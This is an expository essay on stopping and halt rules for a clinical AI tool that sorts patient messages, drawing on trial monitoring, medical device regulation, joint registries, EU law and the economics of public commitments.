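The British trial THRIVE plans to enrol 6,660 people having treatment for varicose veins, to learn whether blood-thinning drugs prevent dangerous clots. Its protocol, *Evaluating pharmacological THRomboprophylaxis in Individuals undergoing superficial endoVEnous treatment* (Machin, Whittley and colleagues, 2024), allows the committee to stop the trial at any time if it judges that the drugs are causing avoidable harm, and explicitly rules out a statistical criterion for this decision. The protocol does set exact thresholds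 for recruitment, with fewer than 725 participants after nine months rated red and more than 1,450 rated green.

The drugs may prevent clots but cause bleeding. A fixed limit on bleeds would ignore the clots prevented, which is a good reason not to set one. But without a limit, a committee can get used to a slowly rising number of bleeds, and nobody outside the committee can tell whether it has.

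The third trial, ARISE FLUIDS, compares two ways of raising blood pressure in 1,000 people with septic shock. Doctors either give a large volume of fluid first, or give less fluid and start drugs that tighten the blood vessels earlier. *Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation* (Howe, Macdonald and colleagues, 2025) describes one planned interim analysis, after the first 500 patients had been followed for 90 days. The threshold for benefit was a p-value of 0.005. The trial had no preset safety rule and no plan to stop for futility, which means stopping because a trial is unlikely to show anything. CLOVERS, an American trial of a similar question, had stopped for futility after 1,563 of its planned 2,320 patients.

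ARISE FLUIDS has a stopping rule for benefit but none for harm, which appears to reverse FDA's asymmetry. The benefit rule still partly serves as a harm rule, because both treatments are accepted care and strong evidence that one is better is also evidence that the other is worse.

Neither excuse applies well to a message-reading tool, because the tool is new and everyone knows beforehand which error will hurt people. The developer can set a numerical limit on misses and still let the committee stop the tool for harms that nobody predicted.

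### Binding and non-binding rules

If the interim results in THRIVE cross the futility boundary, the committee may recommend stopping, but a separate steering committee may disagree. Statisticians call such a rule non-binding, whereas a binding rule would require the trial to stop.

The difference affects the error rates. A trial that promises to stop early if results are poor can set an easier final test, because some bad treatments that would have passed by luck never get that far. Suppose the clinic tests the message reader on two batches of 25 emergencies. It stops if the tool misses two or more in the first batch, and otherwise passes the tool with up to three misses in all 50. A tool that misses 10% of emergencies then passes 16% of the time. But if the clinic ignores the first result and carries on, the same tool passes 25% of the time, so anyone who promised the 16% figure understated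 the risk.

A non-binding design assumes from the start that people may ignore the early stop. The clinic would either quote the 25% figure or lower it to 11% by allowing only two misses in 50. It could then continue after a bad first batch, and the quoted figure would still be correct.

FDA generally recommends non-binding futility rules, partly for this reason and partly because a decision to stop for futility usually needs information that the boundary leaves out, such as side effects or a second measure of success. The E20 draft applies similar reasoning to other planned changes. For example, a trial might plan to continue with whichever of two doses works better, then find that they work equally well and the higher one has an unexpected side effect. The plan should allow the committee to depart from the rule and list in advance the factors that could justify doing so. If the statistics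 depend on following the rule strictly, the protocol has to state this.

Researchers at the MRC Biostatistics Unit in Cambridge object that this allows a sponsor to justify a design convincingly on paper and then run a trial that hardly resembles it. They want the guideline to explain when departures from the plan are acceptable, and they want sponsors to simulate how departures by the committee would affect the error rates.

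The clinic can do that calculation in one line. Under the specimen rule, a tool that misses 10% of emergencies gets through the first test 11% of the time. If the director overrides one halt in five, that rises to 29%. A developer who quotes the 11% figure but keeps a broad right to override makes the mistake the Cambridge researchers describe.

Their objection is also stronger for halts that protect patients than for futility stops. A sponsor that ignores a futility boundary mostly wastes time and money, though it exposes more people to a treatment that probably doesn't work. A clinic that ignores a halt leaves patients relying on a tool that may well be over its error limit, and allowing for this in the statistics doesn't make those patients safer. So the regulators' preference for non-binding futility rules is a poor argument for making the halt rule non-binding, though it is a better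 one for letting the committee stop a tool whose numbers still look acceptable.

### A trial stopped for harm

In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress extra heartbeats, because people with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested three of these drugs against a placebo. Patients entered the comparison only if a drug had already suppressed their extra beats.

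In April 1989, the investigators stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, on the advice of the monitoring board. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on these drugs (7.7%) had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). Thirty-three patients on the drugs and nine on placebo had either died from an abnormal heart rhythm or survived a cardiac arrest. The difference in total deaths was about 3.9 standard errors, which would have crossed even the limit in DOSE VF.

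Without the placebo group, people might have blamed the deaths on the disease. Some heart attack survivors die within a year whatever their doctors do, and an individual death looks much the same with or without the drug. The trial also shows that proxy measures can mislead. The message reader could have a very low miss rate in tests and still harm patients, for instance by making nurses less attentive to the messages it doesn't flag.

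### Why early results exaggerate

When a trial stops early, its estimate of the effect tends to be too extreme, even if stopping was the right decision. A trial is most likely to cross its stopping boundary when chance has pushed the results toward it.

Bassler and colleagues (2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials that addressed the same questions but had not stopped early. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. If the full-length trials showed that a treatment cut the risk of death by 20%, the stopped trials would typically show a cut of about 43%. The gap was largest in trials with fewer than 500 events and did not clearly depend on whether a trial had a formal stopping rule.

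The comparison probably overstates the bias somewhat, because trials with lucky early results tend to stop, leaving too few lucky results among the trials that run to the end. Still, a reader who sees only the stopped trial will usually expect too much of the treatment. Statisticians have methods to correct the estimate, but the MRC Biostatistics Unit found that very few adaptive trials report a corrected estimate.

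Halts for harm produce the same bias in the other direction. Suppose the clinic counts after 40 emergencies and halts the tool at six misses, as under Pocock's boundary. A tool with a true miss rate of 10% has a 21% chance of being halted at that look. When that happens, its observed miss rate is at least 15% and averages 17%. The halt is correct, because the tool's true miss rate is over the 5% limit, but the director shouldn't tell patients that the tool usually misses one emergency in six.

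The bias can also make an ineffective repair look successful. If the developer changes nothing and tests the same tool on 40 new emergencies, its miss rate will average 10%, which looks like a seven-point improvement. The clinic should compare the repaired tool's miss rate with the limit rather than with the earlier result, since almost any tool will look better than it did when it failed.

### A stopping rule for an AI coach

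*Development and validation of a voice-based conversational artificial intelligence coaching agent* (Back, Choi and Youn, 2026) gives an example from a planned trial of an AI product. The trial will randomise 86 elite athletes in South Korea to four weeks of sessions with a talking AI coach, which is meant to reduce anxiety before competitions, or to a wordless relaxation recording. The worst danger is that an athlete tells the software about suicidal thoughts and no human finds out, so a detector reads the transcripts and grades any risk on three levels. Level 3 calls for immediately alerting the athlete's emergency contact and, if the study psychiatrist thinks it necessary, the emergency services.

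Any one of these events suspends enrolment and all further sessions:

- two or more level 3 alerts across the trial
- a suicide attempt or a suicide
- a psychiatric hospital stay that the psychiatrist considers at least possibly related to taking part
- any other serious adverse event so judged
- a level 3 statement that the detector missed, once a reviewer has confirmed it

The principal investigator must suspend the trial on the day somebody recognises the event, notify the university's ethics board within 24 hours and send it a report within five working days. Athletes already in the trial continue to fill in the questionnaires so the researchers can keep monitoring them. Sessions and enrolment can't resume until the board approves, and if it refuses, the trial ends. The researchers must report every suspension with the results.

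This rule is binding and specifies the action, the deadline and the restart condition better than the published text of the three medical protocols does. The ethics board's veto also matters because the trial has no data monitoring committee. Back and colleagues explain that it has none because it is small, short and non-invasive, takes place at one centre and has no interim analysis of whether the coach works. That is reasonable, but it leaves the ongoing review of safety data to the principal investigator and the study psychiatrist, who both belong to the trial team.

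Two of the triggers depend on how well the software and its auditors work. The first counts alerts whether or not they are confirmed, although the separate rule for withdrawing an individual athlete requires a confirmed alert. The researchers deliberately set the detector to catch too much rather than too little, so false alerts alone could halt the trial. If all 43 athletes in the coaching group complete their 12 sessions, and the detector raises a false level 3 alert in one session out of 250, there is about a 61% chance of at least two false alerts. Counting only confirmed alerts would avoid this, if the psychiatrist reviews each alert the same day.

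The last trigger has the opposite problem, because it depends on someone finding the missed statement. A clinician audits a random 10% of sessions, plus all sessions in the week before a serious alert, an adverse event or a withdrawal for psychological reasons. If an athlete says something alarming in an otherwise uneventful week, the audit has only about a one in ten chance of including that session, so the absence of a halt is weak evidence that the detector missed nothing.

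The detector must also pass a test before the trial begins. It must catch at least 95% of level 3 statements, and at least 90% of those at levels 2 and 3 together, in a set the developers haven't used. Back and colleagues will report Wilson intervals but use the observed rates to decide whether the detector passes. They plan to use at least 100 statements at levels 2 and 3. With 100, a detector can miss ten and still meet the 90% threshold, although the interval for its miss rate extends to 17%. If only 20 of the statements are at level 3, it can miss one of those, and the interval for its level 3 miss rate then extends to 24%. A detector that fails can be revised and tested again on new statements. One that really misses 10% of level 3 statements would have a 39% chance of passing a 20-statement test, and a 77% chance of passing at least one of three, even if the revisions didn't improve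 it. The team will, however, publish the number of attempts.

### Control groups and changing software

The developer of an AI tool can adopt most of these arrangements at little cost. It can write a charter, have outsiders label the cases and ask three qualified people to review the counts. If 100 clinics use the message reader, they can share one committee.

The control group is harder to copy. FDA notes that a single case may be enough to implicate a drug when the side effect is rare and distinctive. But older people have heart attacks with or without the drug, so a committee has to compare the rates in the treated and control groups. The message reader falls between these cases because a physician can see from one message that the tool missed an emergency, but can't always tell whether an earlier phone call would have prevented the injury.

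In DOSE VF, each paramedic service switched to another type of shock every six months, in random order. The 100 clinics could make a similar comparison. Half would use the tool while nurses in the other half read every message as it arrives, and then the two halves would swap. In six months the clinics would see about 10,000 emergencies, 5,000 in each half. If delays injured 40 patients in the clinics without the tool and 80 in those with it, the committee could rule out chance. A single clinic has only one or two such injuries a year, too few for this comparison, so it has to rely on the miss rate.

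Keeping results from the developer works during a test but not for long afterwards. A drug company can't repair a drug halfway through a trial, but a software developer who sees the missed messages may be able to fix the fault that week. The committee can withhold all results until the test ends, then release the missed messages and stop using them in future tests.

The repair makes results harder to combine, because the next patients use a different product. In a drug trial, the first and last patients receive the same drug, so the committee can add their results together. Back and colleagues keep this advantage by freezing the whole coach, including a dated version of its language model, before the first athlete joins. If a defect or the model's supplier forces a change, they will record it as a departure from the protocol and tell the ethics board. The freeze is practical because each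 athlete uses the coach for only four weeks. A clinic that uses a tool for five years will need security fixes and may lose access to the original model, so its committee has to know about each change before it happens and count misses separately for each version.

An ethics board oversees the coach because the coach is part of a research study. A finished tool that a developer sells to a clinic may have no such board, so their contract has to name the person outside the company who can refuse a restart.

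## How medical devices are held to limits and withdrawn

A message reader sold to clinics may have no ethics board overseeing it, but it will usually have a regulator, because software that helps diagnose patients generally counts as a medical device. Regulators apply numerical limits most firmly before a device goes on sale. Once patients are using it, a bad number more often leads to an investigation than to a withdrawal.

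### Performance goals before approval

Many device studies have no control group, so the company compares its result with a number that it and the regulator agreed on beforehand. FDA's *Design Considerations for Pivotal Clinical Investigations* calls this number an objective performance criterion if it comes from a solid record of past trials or patient registries. If the evidence is thinner, the usual term is performance goal.

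Either way, the study passes or fails. But nobody can check the number against the patients who happen to enrol, so a poor device can pass a study full of easy cases.

The best-known AI example is IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. In 2018 it became the first AI system the FDA authorised to give a diagnosis without a doctor checking the images. For *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care practices. Staff with four hours' training took the photographs for the system. Certified photographers then took more detailed ones, which expert readers graded without seeing the system's answers. The analysis covered the 819 people who had usable results from both the system and the readers, of whom 198 had more than mild disease.

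The trial had one goal for sensitivity, which is one minus the miss rate, and another for specificity, which is one minus the false alarm rate:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Correct results | 173 of 198 | 556 of 621 |
| Observed rate | 87.4% | 89.5% |
| Lower bound (one-sided, 97.5%) | 81.1% | 86.5% |
| Rate the system had to be shown to exceed | 75% | 77.5% |
| Higher rate named in the plan | 85% | 82.5% |

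The trial succeeded if the data ruled out a sensitivity of 75% or less and a specificity of 77.5% or less. The abstract reports that the system beat endpoints of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, but in the statistical plan these were the alternative hypotheses, which helped to determine the sample size. The lower confidence bound for specificity also exceeded 82.5%, but for sensitivity only the point estimate exceeded 85%.

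A system tested on 198 people with the disease can miss up to 37 of them and still keep the lower bound of the Wilson interval for its sensitivity above 75%. To keep it above 85%, the system can miss no more than 19. IDx-DR missed 25, so it meets the 75% threshold but not the 85% one.

This is Rule B with a limit of 25% on misses, five times the clinic's limit. Abràmoff and colleagues defend the system's performance by comparing it with that of eye doctors, who detected between 33% and 73% of cases in earlier studies that used the same standard. Fewer than half of people with diabetes go for their recommended eye examinations. The system also detected the disease in 37 of the 38 people whose sight it threatened, although with so few cases the lower end of the interval is 86%. After a miss, there is usually still time for a later examination to find the disease, unlike after a missed heart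 attack.

IDx paid for the trial but had little opportunity to influence it once it began. The company froze the software beforehand, and an outside firm held the system and its results where IDx couldn't access them. Nobody analysed the data early, and the system had to meet both goals.

The choice of patients is easier to criticise. Partway through, the organisers began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar to get more participants with the disease. They had planned for this and corrected the specificity, which rose to 90.7%, but they did not correct the sensitivity, although such patients may have more advanced disease that is easier to detect.

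The measured sensitivity also depends on how missing results are counted. Forty people had no expert grading. When Abràmoff and colleagues assumed that the system was wrong about all 40, its sensitivity fell to 80.7%. Their interval for this worst case starts at 76.7%, but a Wilson interval on roughly the same counts would start at about 75%, right at the goal. The system couldn't read the photographs of another 33 people, ten of whom had the disease. Counting those ten as misses would lower the sensitivity to 83%. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, a later comparison with examinations by an ophthalmologist, also found lower sensitivity and specificity when it included patients without a readable image. A halt rule should state in advance how to count cases on which the tool gives no answer. For the message reader, one such case could be a patient who sends a photograph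 of a rash.

An almost identical version of IDx-DR had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. Sensitivity was ten points lower in ordinary practices, which is a good reason to apply the limit to a test in the clinic rather than to a developer's benchmark.

### When the software changes

IDx froze its system for the trial, but developers usually want to keep improving their software after approval. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how they can do this without a new application for every update. The company's first application to sell the device includes a plan that covers the changes it expects to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and their possible effects. FDA reviews the plan along with the device.

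The plan includes acceptance criteria, the results an update must achieve. According to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*, a company needs a new submission for any change that is not in the plan or cannot meet those criteria. The company therefore cannot release a failed update unless FDA approves it separately. The guidance is nonbinding, but an authorised plan becomes part of the device's description, and the company must follow it exactly.

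StarFish Medical, a device design company, describes an example from the guidance. Software in an intensive care unit monitors patients' vital signs and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the software to reduce false alarms, provided that its sensitivity stays within a set margin of its previous level. This margin, which statisticians call a non-inferiority margin, limits how many more emergencies the software can miss in exchange for fewer false alarms.

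A tight margin takes a lot of data. Suppose the clinic's developer must show that a new version's miss rate is at most one percentage point higher than the old one's. If the two versions are equally good and disagree on 2% of emergencies, the developer needs about 1,600 emergencies for an 80% chance of showing this, and the clinic would take eight years to collect them. A three-point margin needs only about 175, but it allows a version that misses nearly 5% of emergencies to replace one that misses 2%. The plan should also compare every update with the version that FDA first authorised, so that the baseline stays fixed.

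A change control plan is a halt rule for updates only. If an update fails, the old version stays in use, even if the developer wrote the update because that version had begun to miss more emergencies. Blocking the bad update doesn't help patients who still depend on the faulty version, so the clinic needs a separate limit for the version it is running.

### How registries flag hips and knees

Applying such a limit requires counting failures after the device goes on sale. Orthopaedic surgeons do this unusually well. When an artificial hip or knee fails, the patient often needs a revision, a second operation to remove, replace or add a part. National registries record the first operation and any revision, so they can calculate how often each type of implant fails. Zhou, Wall and colleagues (2025), in *Data Resource Profile*, report that the Australian registry captures 99% of the country's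 joint replacements and has recorded more than two million since 1999.

The British and Australian registries both publish the criterion they use to flag an implant. NJR (2024), the National Joint Registry for England and several neighbouring jurisdictions, counts revisions per 100 prosthesis-years (100 implants followed for one year, or 50 for two). It reports an implant to the British regulator, the MHRA, if the implant's revision rate is more than twice its group's, "allowing for confidence intervals". On data to December 2023, the list of reported implants contained 12 hip stems, 12 hip cups, 34 combinations of the two and 18 brands of knee.

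The Australian registry reviews implants in three stages. A computer first picks out implants with more than twice the typical revision rate of their class. Statisticians and the registry's clinical directors then check whether the patients' age or some other factor explains the difference. If not, an independent panel of surgeons decides whether to name the implant in the annual report.

Both registries use a factor of two, but their statistical tests seem to differ. Hoogervorst, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safety notices and registry outlier data measure different aspects of safety*, quote the Australian test. The implant's revision rate must be more than twice the group's, and an implant with the group's ordinary rate must have less than a 5% chance of that many revisions. The British test, as worded, seems to require the lower bound of the implant's rate to be more than twice the group's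 rate, which is much harder to meet.

Suppose a class of implants averages 0.5 revisions per 100 prosthesis-years, and a new implant has accumulated 1,000 prosthesis-years. An ordinary implant would have five revisions by then. The Australian test flags the new one at 11 and the British test, read this way, at 18. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, gives the chance of a flag:

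| True revision rate of the implant | Australian test (11 revisions) | British test (18 revisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the group | 1.4% | under 0.1% |
| Twice the group's | 42% | 1.4% |
| Three times | 88% | 25% |
| Four times | 99% | 70% |

The Australian test catches bad implants much sooner, but a registry that uses it to screen hundreds of implants will flag some ordinary ones by chance. The registry can tolerate these false alarms because a first flag leads only to a closer analysis. Few of its published findings have needed correcting. By 2011 it had identified 78 implants or combinations, and had removed another five hip implants from the list after further analysis.

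### Limits that move and brands that hide

A criterion of "twice the group's rate" depends on which implants are in the group. If many of them are bad, the average is high and a mediocre implant looks normal. For Australian hip replacements, leaving out older designs and those already flagged lowers the group's ten-year revision rate from 4.9% to 4.3%, and the stricter comparison flags 13 more components. According to Lewis, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Lay Summary*, the registry now limits almost all its analyses to implants still in use. A relative limit becomes stricter as the field improves, but it can also flag an implant that hasn't become any worse.

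A good average can also hide a bad version of a product. The NexGen knee comes in many combinations of parts, and one of them has among the lowest revision rates in the Australian data, about 3% after ten years. But MHRA's *NexGen Knee replacement* (2023) warned that two other combinations had higher revision rates than the average knee in the British registry, and asked hospitals to offer the affected patients extra follow-up. The same problem arose with the Spanish messages. Registries now analyse variants separately to address it, which they can do because they have so many patients.

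Some limits are absolute, such as those Tucker (2023) presents from ODEP, a British panel that rates implants for the hospitals that buy them. In one set of ratings, the upper end of the 95% interval for the revision rate must be below a limit, which rises from 5.5% to 8.5% with the length of follow-up. For the panel's B ratings, only the lower end has to stay within a limit, which rises from 3.5% to 6.5%. The first criterion is an example of Rule B, and the second of Rule A. At the shortest follow-up, by the Wilson interval, an implant in 100 patients could have at most one revision under the first criterion and seven under the second. ODEP also requires at least 100 patients for a B rating, so a manufacturer can't qualify with a handful of cases and a very wide interval.

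### The ASR hip

The ASR, a hip implant made by the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary DePuy, shows how long it can take to withdraw a device after it has been flagged. It came in two versions, a cap that resurfaced the top of the patient's own thigh bone and a total hip replacement. Both had a metal ball moving in a metal cup.

The Australian registry found a significantly higher revision rate for the resurfacing version in 2007 and for the total hip in 2008. (Zhou and colleagues give the opposite order.) DePuy's hips left the Australian market in December 2009. In August 2010, after registries in New Zealand and Britain had confirmed the problem, DePuy recalled both versions worldwide. It cited British figures showing that about 12% of the resurfacing devices and 13% of the total hips had needed revision within five years. By then about 93,000 people had received one.

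So at least two years passed between the signal and the withdrawal in Australia, and roughly three between the signal and the worldwide withdrawal. The harm began before the signal, because a poor implant takes time to fail and the registry's annual report, published in September, includes data only up to the previous December. If the first flag came in the 2007 report, it was based on operations and revisions up to the end of 2006.

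Suspending new ASR operations during the investigation would have done patients little harm even if the flag had turned out to be false, because surgeons could choose other hips with good records. A single country's results might have reflected how its surgeons used the device, and agreement between three registries is much stronger evidence than a result from one. These points support a long investigation better than they support continued sales.

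Australian surgeons used the ASR much less after the registry named it, and some didn't wait for the company to act. The registry later warned about all metal-on-metal hips with large heads, and in the year after its 2010 report, use of these hips was 86% below the 2009 peak. The ASR was recalled worldwide at about the same time, so the drop wasn't all due to the report. Still, publishing a number can reduce a device's use without any legal power, as long as the people who choose the device read it and have alternatives.

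The recall could not remove the hip implants patients already had. A clinic can turn off software the same day, so the developer of an AI tool has less excuse for taking years to act on a warning sign.

### Flags that lead to an investigation

None of the registries' criteria obliges anyone to withdraw an implant. In 2019 the Australian registry (AOANJRR) identified ten new implants with high revision rates and referred them to the national regulator "for further review", according to the Australian Orthopaedic Association's *Australian joint replacement registry reaches milestone in reporting*. The regulator can suspend an implant it considers unsafe. But the registry's *Prostheses Investigations* (2025) has a category called "Re-identified and still used", for implants that the registry has flagged more than once and surgeons still implant.

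Hoogervorst and colleagues checked how often a knee implant flagged by registries leads to a public warning. They searched the websites of health ministries and regulators in 13 countries for safety notices, which manufacturers send out when they recall a device, change its instructions or take other corrective action. Of 35 flagged implants that were still on the market, nine had no notice.

This figure has two faults that bias it in opposite directions. The study left out knee implants that were no longer on the market, so it missed the cases in which a flag worked best. It also counted any notice for a brand as a match, even one about packaging or labels, so some of the other 26 implants may never have had a warning about their revision rate. Twelve more implants had notices but no flag, and their revision rates were lower than those of the implants with both, which makes sense because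 a registry can't detect labelling faults.

A low threshold can reasonably trigger an investigation and a higher one a withdrawal, but these systems set a number only for the first. After a product is flagged, a panel, a regulator or a manufacturer has to decide whether its performance is bad enough to withdraw it, with the product already in use and no deadline for the decision. The clinic can avoid this by writing down both thresholds in advance, as the specimen rule does with 11 and 17 misses. It could also add a deadline, so that the tool is switched off if an investigation hasn't cleared it within, say, 30 days.

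### European duties to report and to correct

European law has a similar gap between numbers and consequences. Article 88 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to report any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects. The duty applies if the increase could significantly change the balance of benefit and risk and has led, or may lead, to unacceptable risks. Serious incidents fall under a separate reporting duty.

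The manufacturer must specify in advance, in its monitoring plan, how it will detect an increase in incidents and over what period. It compares the incidents with the frequency it predicted in its technical documents. This resembles a halt rule, except that the article requires the manufacturer to send a report rather than to halt. The authorities may then make their own assessment and require further measures.

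The manufacturer's forecast affects how many incidents trigger a report, because an increase is measured against it. A device that performs exactly as badly as forecast shows no increase. Suppose the developer of the message reader tracks harmless misses, counts them after every 50 emergencies, and calls an increase significant if the forecast gave a count at least that high less than a 5% probability. If the forecast miss rate is 2%, four misses trigger a report. If it is 5%, six do. A pessimistic forecast therefore gives the developer more leeway later, but makes the device look worse when the developer applies for approval.

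Article 20 of the EU's AI Act goes further. A provider that considers, or has reason to consider, that its high-risk AI system doesn't comply with the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. The provider must also tell distributors and, where applicable, the organisations that use the system. If the system endangers people's health or safety, the provider must investigate the causes immediately and inform the authorities. The Medical Device Regulation already imposes a similar duty to correct, withdraw or recall a device that breaks its rules.

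Providers don't have to meet Article 20 yet. Under a July 2026 amendment to the Act, the duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, including triage of emergency patients. The duties start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. A tool that sorts patients' messages could belong to either group.

Article 20 requires the strong action that Article 88 lacks, but it sets no numerical threshold. A provider could see 12 misses in 200 emergencies and sincerely believe that it has no "reason to consider" the tool defective. A halt rule can supply the missing threshold. The Act requires providers to declare a high-risk system's accuracy in its instructions. If the developer has declared a miss rate of at most 5% and has also written that 17 misses in 200 will count as proof of a higher rate, it will find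 it hard to argue after the seventeenth miss that it had no reason to act.

### Whether anyone is counting

All these rules depend on someone noticing the errors, and for clinical AI that often doesn't happen. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, write that most AI systems in use in radiology lack robust performance monitoring. Radiology accounts for about 76% of the AI devices that the FDA has authorised. Hospitals that do check mostly review a small number of past, hand-labelled cases. Fang and colleagues give no count of monitored tools, so "most" is their informed judgment, and they have an interest in the claim because they are promoting their own monitoring method.

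Some monitoring covers too few cases to trigger a halt rule reliably. Suppose a hospital reviews 50 brain scans every three months to check a bleed-detection tool, and five of the scans show a bleed. Under Rule A with a 5% limit, two missed bleeds would halt the tool. But a tool that misses one bleed in five, four times the limit, has only a 26% chance of missing two or more.

Fang and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need labels for each new case. Five smaller models analyse the same scan as the main tool, and the share that agree with it is used to measure confidence. In a test on nearly 3,000 scans, warnings of low confidence helped radiologists catch the main tool's mistakes when it reported a bleed, but the false alarms often outweighed the benefit when it reported no bleed and bleeds were rare. The clinic is in the second situation, since only 2% of its messages are emergencies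 and the dangerous mistakes are among the messages the tool didn't flag. A sudden rise in disagreement could still prompt the clinic to start a new test, but the clinic can't compare it with the 5% limit because it isn't a miss rate.

Joint registries have an advantage that is hard to reproduce, since a failed hip brings the patient back to a surgeon and the hospital records the operation whether or not anyone suspected the implant. A missed emergency may leave no such record, because the patient calls an ambulance or gets better and nobody connects either event with an unflagged message.

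The clinic has to look for its misses, and it can't find many alone. If its nurses stopped reading unflagged messages and a physician checked a random tenth of them, the physician would find about one miss a year at the 5% limit. At twice that miss rate, the physician would find about two, and nobody could distinguish the increase from chance. If 100 clinics pooled the results of the same check, they would find about eight misses a month at the limit and 17 at twice the limit, and the difference would usually be clear within a month or two. Developers of clinical AI could pay for this shared count through a levy, as implant makers in Australia have paid part of the cost of the country's joint registry since 2009.

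## What changes when the rule is public

The 100 clinics can pool their counts only if they know which errors to count and how many are too many, so the developer has to show them its halt rule. It could also put the rule on its website. "Public" can mean four things: the developer publishes the rule, publishes the results, lets somebody outside the company decide whether to halt, or accepts a penalty for breaking the rule. It can do any one of these without the others.

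| Arrangement | Is the rule open? | Are the results open? | Who decides? | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private rule | No | No | The developer | None from outside |
| Rule on the developer's website | Yes | Only if the developer chooses | The developer | Lost trust, perhaps a lawsuit |
| Clinical trial | Yes, in a registry or protocol | Not until the end | The sponsor, advised by an outside committee | An ethics board can withdraw its approval |
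| Joint registry | Yes | Yes, every year | Surgeons decide whether to name an implant, and its maker or a regulator decides whether to withdraw it | None for ignoring a flag |

Clinical trials keep interim results confidential because early figures can discourage doctors and patients from taking part. Outsiders can accept this because a committee independent of the sponsor sees the figures. If a developer posts a halt rule online but keeps the results private and decides alone whether to halt, outsiders don't have that reason to accept the secrecy.

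### Why a public promise is harder to break

Suppose a halt rule allows the tool to miss at most two of the first 50 emergencies, and it misses four. If the rule is private, the team can raise the limit without anyone outside knowing. If the developer has published the rule, any clinic that learns the count can see that the tool failed.

Clinics can also plan around a published rule. Under the specimen rule's yearly check, 11 or more misses in 200 emergencies end full use, and nurses must at least go back to reading every message as it arrives. A clinic can calculate the yearly chance of this happening, which is about one in 400 if the tool misses 2% of emergencies but 42% if it misses 5%. A clinic that doubts the developer's figures may want to keep a nurse on call.

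The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why people can gain by giving up some of their freedom to choose. A negotiator who has publicly vowed not to accept less than a certain sum would be humiliated by giving way, so the other side has reason to believe the vow. Schelling later applied the idea to people who bind themselves against their own future wishes, such as smokers who want to quit. The developer of the message reader has both reasons to commit. It wants the clinics to believe that it will halt a bad tool, and it knows that it may not want to halt it later.

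A little arithmetic shows what publication adds. Suppose a halt would cost the developer $300,000 in refunds and lost sales. If the clinics discovered that it had ignored its own rule, it would lose $1 million in cancelled contracts. A developer who cares only about money will halt if

chance of discovery × loss if discovered > cost of halting

With invented chances of discovery, the left side looks like this:

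| What the developer has published | Chance of discovery | Expected loss from ignoring the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | $50,000 |
| The rule | 20% | $200,000 |
| The rule and the results | 90% | $900,000 |

Ignoring the rule is profitable in the first two rows. Publishing the rule alone makes a breach more expensive, but not by enough to deter it in this example. A contract that fined the developer another $1 million would raise the figure in the second row to $400,000, so a penalty can make up for some secrecy. The developer could also hand the decision to somebody who wouldn't lose the $300,000. Schelling describes this tactic too. An agent with different incentives may carry out a threat that the person who made it would rather drop.

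The $1 million is the most doubtful number here, because clinics with no other tool to buy may complain but still renew their contracts. The best evidence on this is how AI developers have behaved under their own published rules, which the next section covers.

Publishing the results also gives the developer a new reason to count fewer misses, for example by arguing with the physicians over borderline messages. So the more a public count can hurt the developer, the more important it is that somebody else does the counting.

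### What happened when trials had to register their outcomes

Medicine has tried public commitments on a large scale. Before a clinical trial starts, researchers enter its outcomes in a public, time-stamped registry, as laws in the United States and many other places require. An outcome is something the trial measures, such as deaths within 30 days, and the primary outcome is the one that counts most in judging the result. Researchers who see the data and then report a different outcome are doing much the same thing as a developer who changes the error limit after seeing the tool's results.

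Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked whether researchers kept to what they had registered. They took all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 and compared each report with its pre-trial protocol or registry entry. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the researchers disclosed the change.

Even by that forgiving standard, 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies. Researchers had correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They had also added 365 outcomes without saying they were new, an average of more than five per trial. All five journals had endorsed the reporting guideline that forbids this.

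The team then wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all of theirs, while *The Lancet* printed 80% of those it received, after an average delay of 150 days. Some editors disagreed with the rule itself. The *New England Journal* replied that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report.

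Goldacre and colleagues could detect switched outcomes only because someone had published the original ones. But detecting them took one to seven hours per trial, and the people who could have corrected the reports mostly didn't. A 150-day wait for a correction would be too long for a clinic using a dangerous tool.

The study is weaker evidence on some other points. It has no comparison group of unregistered trials, so it can't rule out that reporting would be even worse without registries. It also doesn't show why researchers changed their outcomes, and many of the changes may be harmless. An undeclared extra secondary outcome matters less than a missing primary outcome, which 13 of the trials had. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review that is more suggestive of bias. It found eight studies of how switching affected the published results, and in half of the trials the switch favoured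 statistically significant outcomes.

A halt rule should be easier to police than a trial's outcomes. The average trial in the study had 12 secondary outcomes, whereas the message reader has one main limit and one count to compare with it. Anyone with both numbers can compare them in a minute. But someone still needs the job of checking and the power to act on a breach, and the developer could give both to the clinics' shared committee.

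### The costs of publishing, and ways to reduce them

A developer that must halt its tool publicly has a reason to choose a limit it is unlikely to exceed. Suppose it expects a true miss rate of 2%. If the first test allows two misses in 50, the tool has an 8% chance of failing in front of customers. Allowing four misses cuts that chance to 0.3%, but it puts patients at greater risk by raising the chance of passing a tool that misses 10% of emergencies from 11% to 43%.

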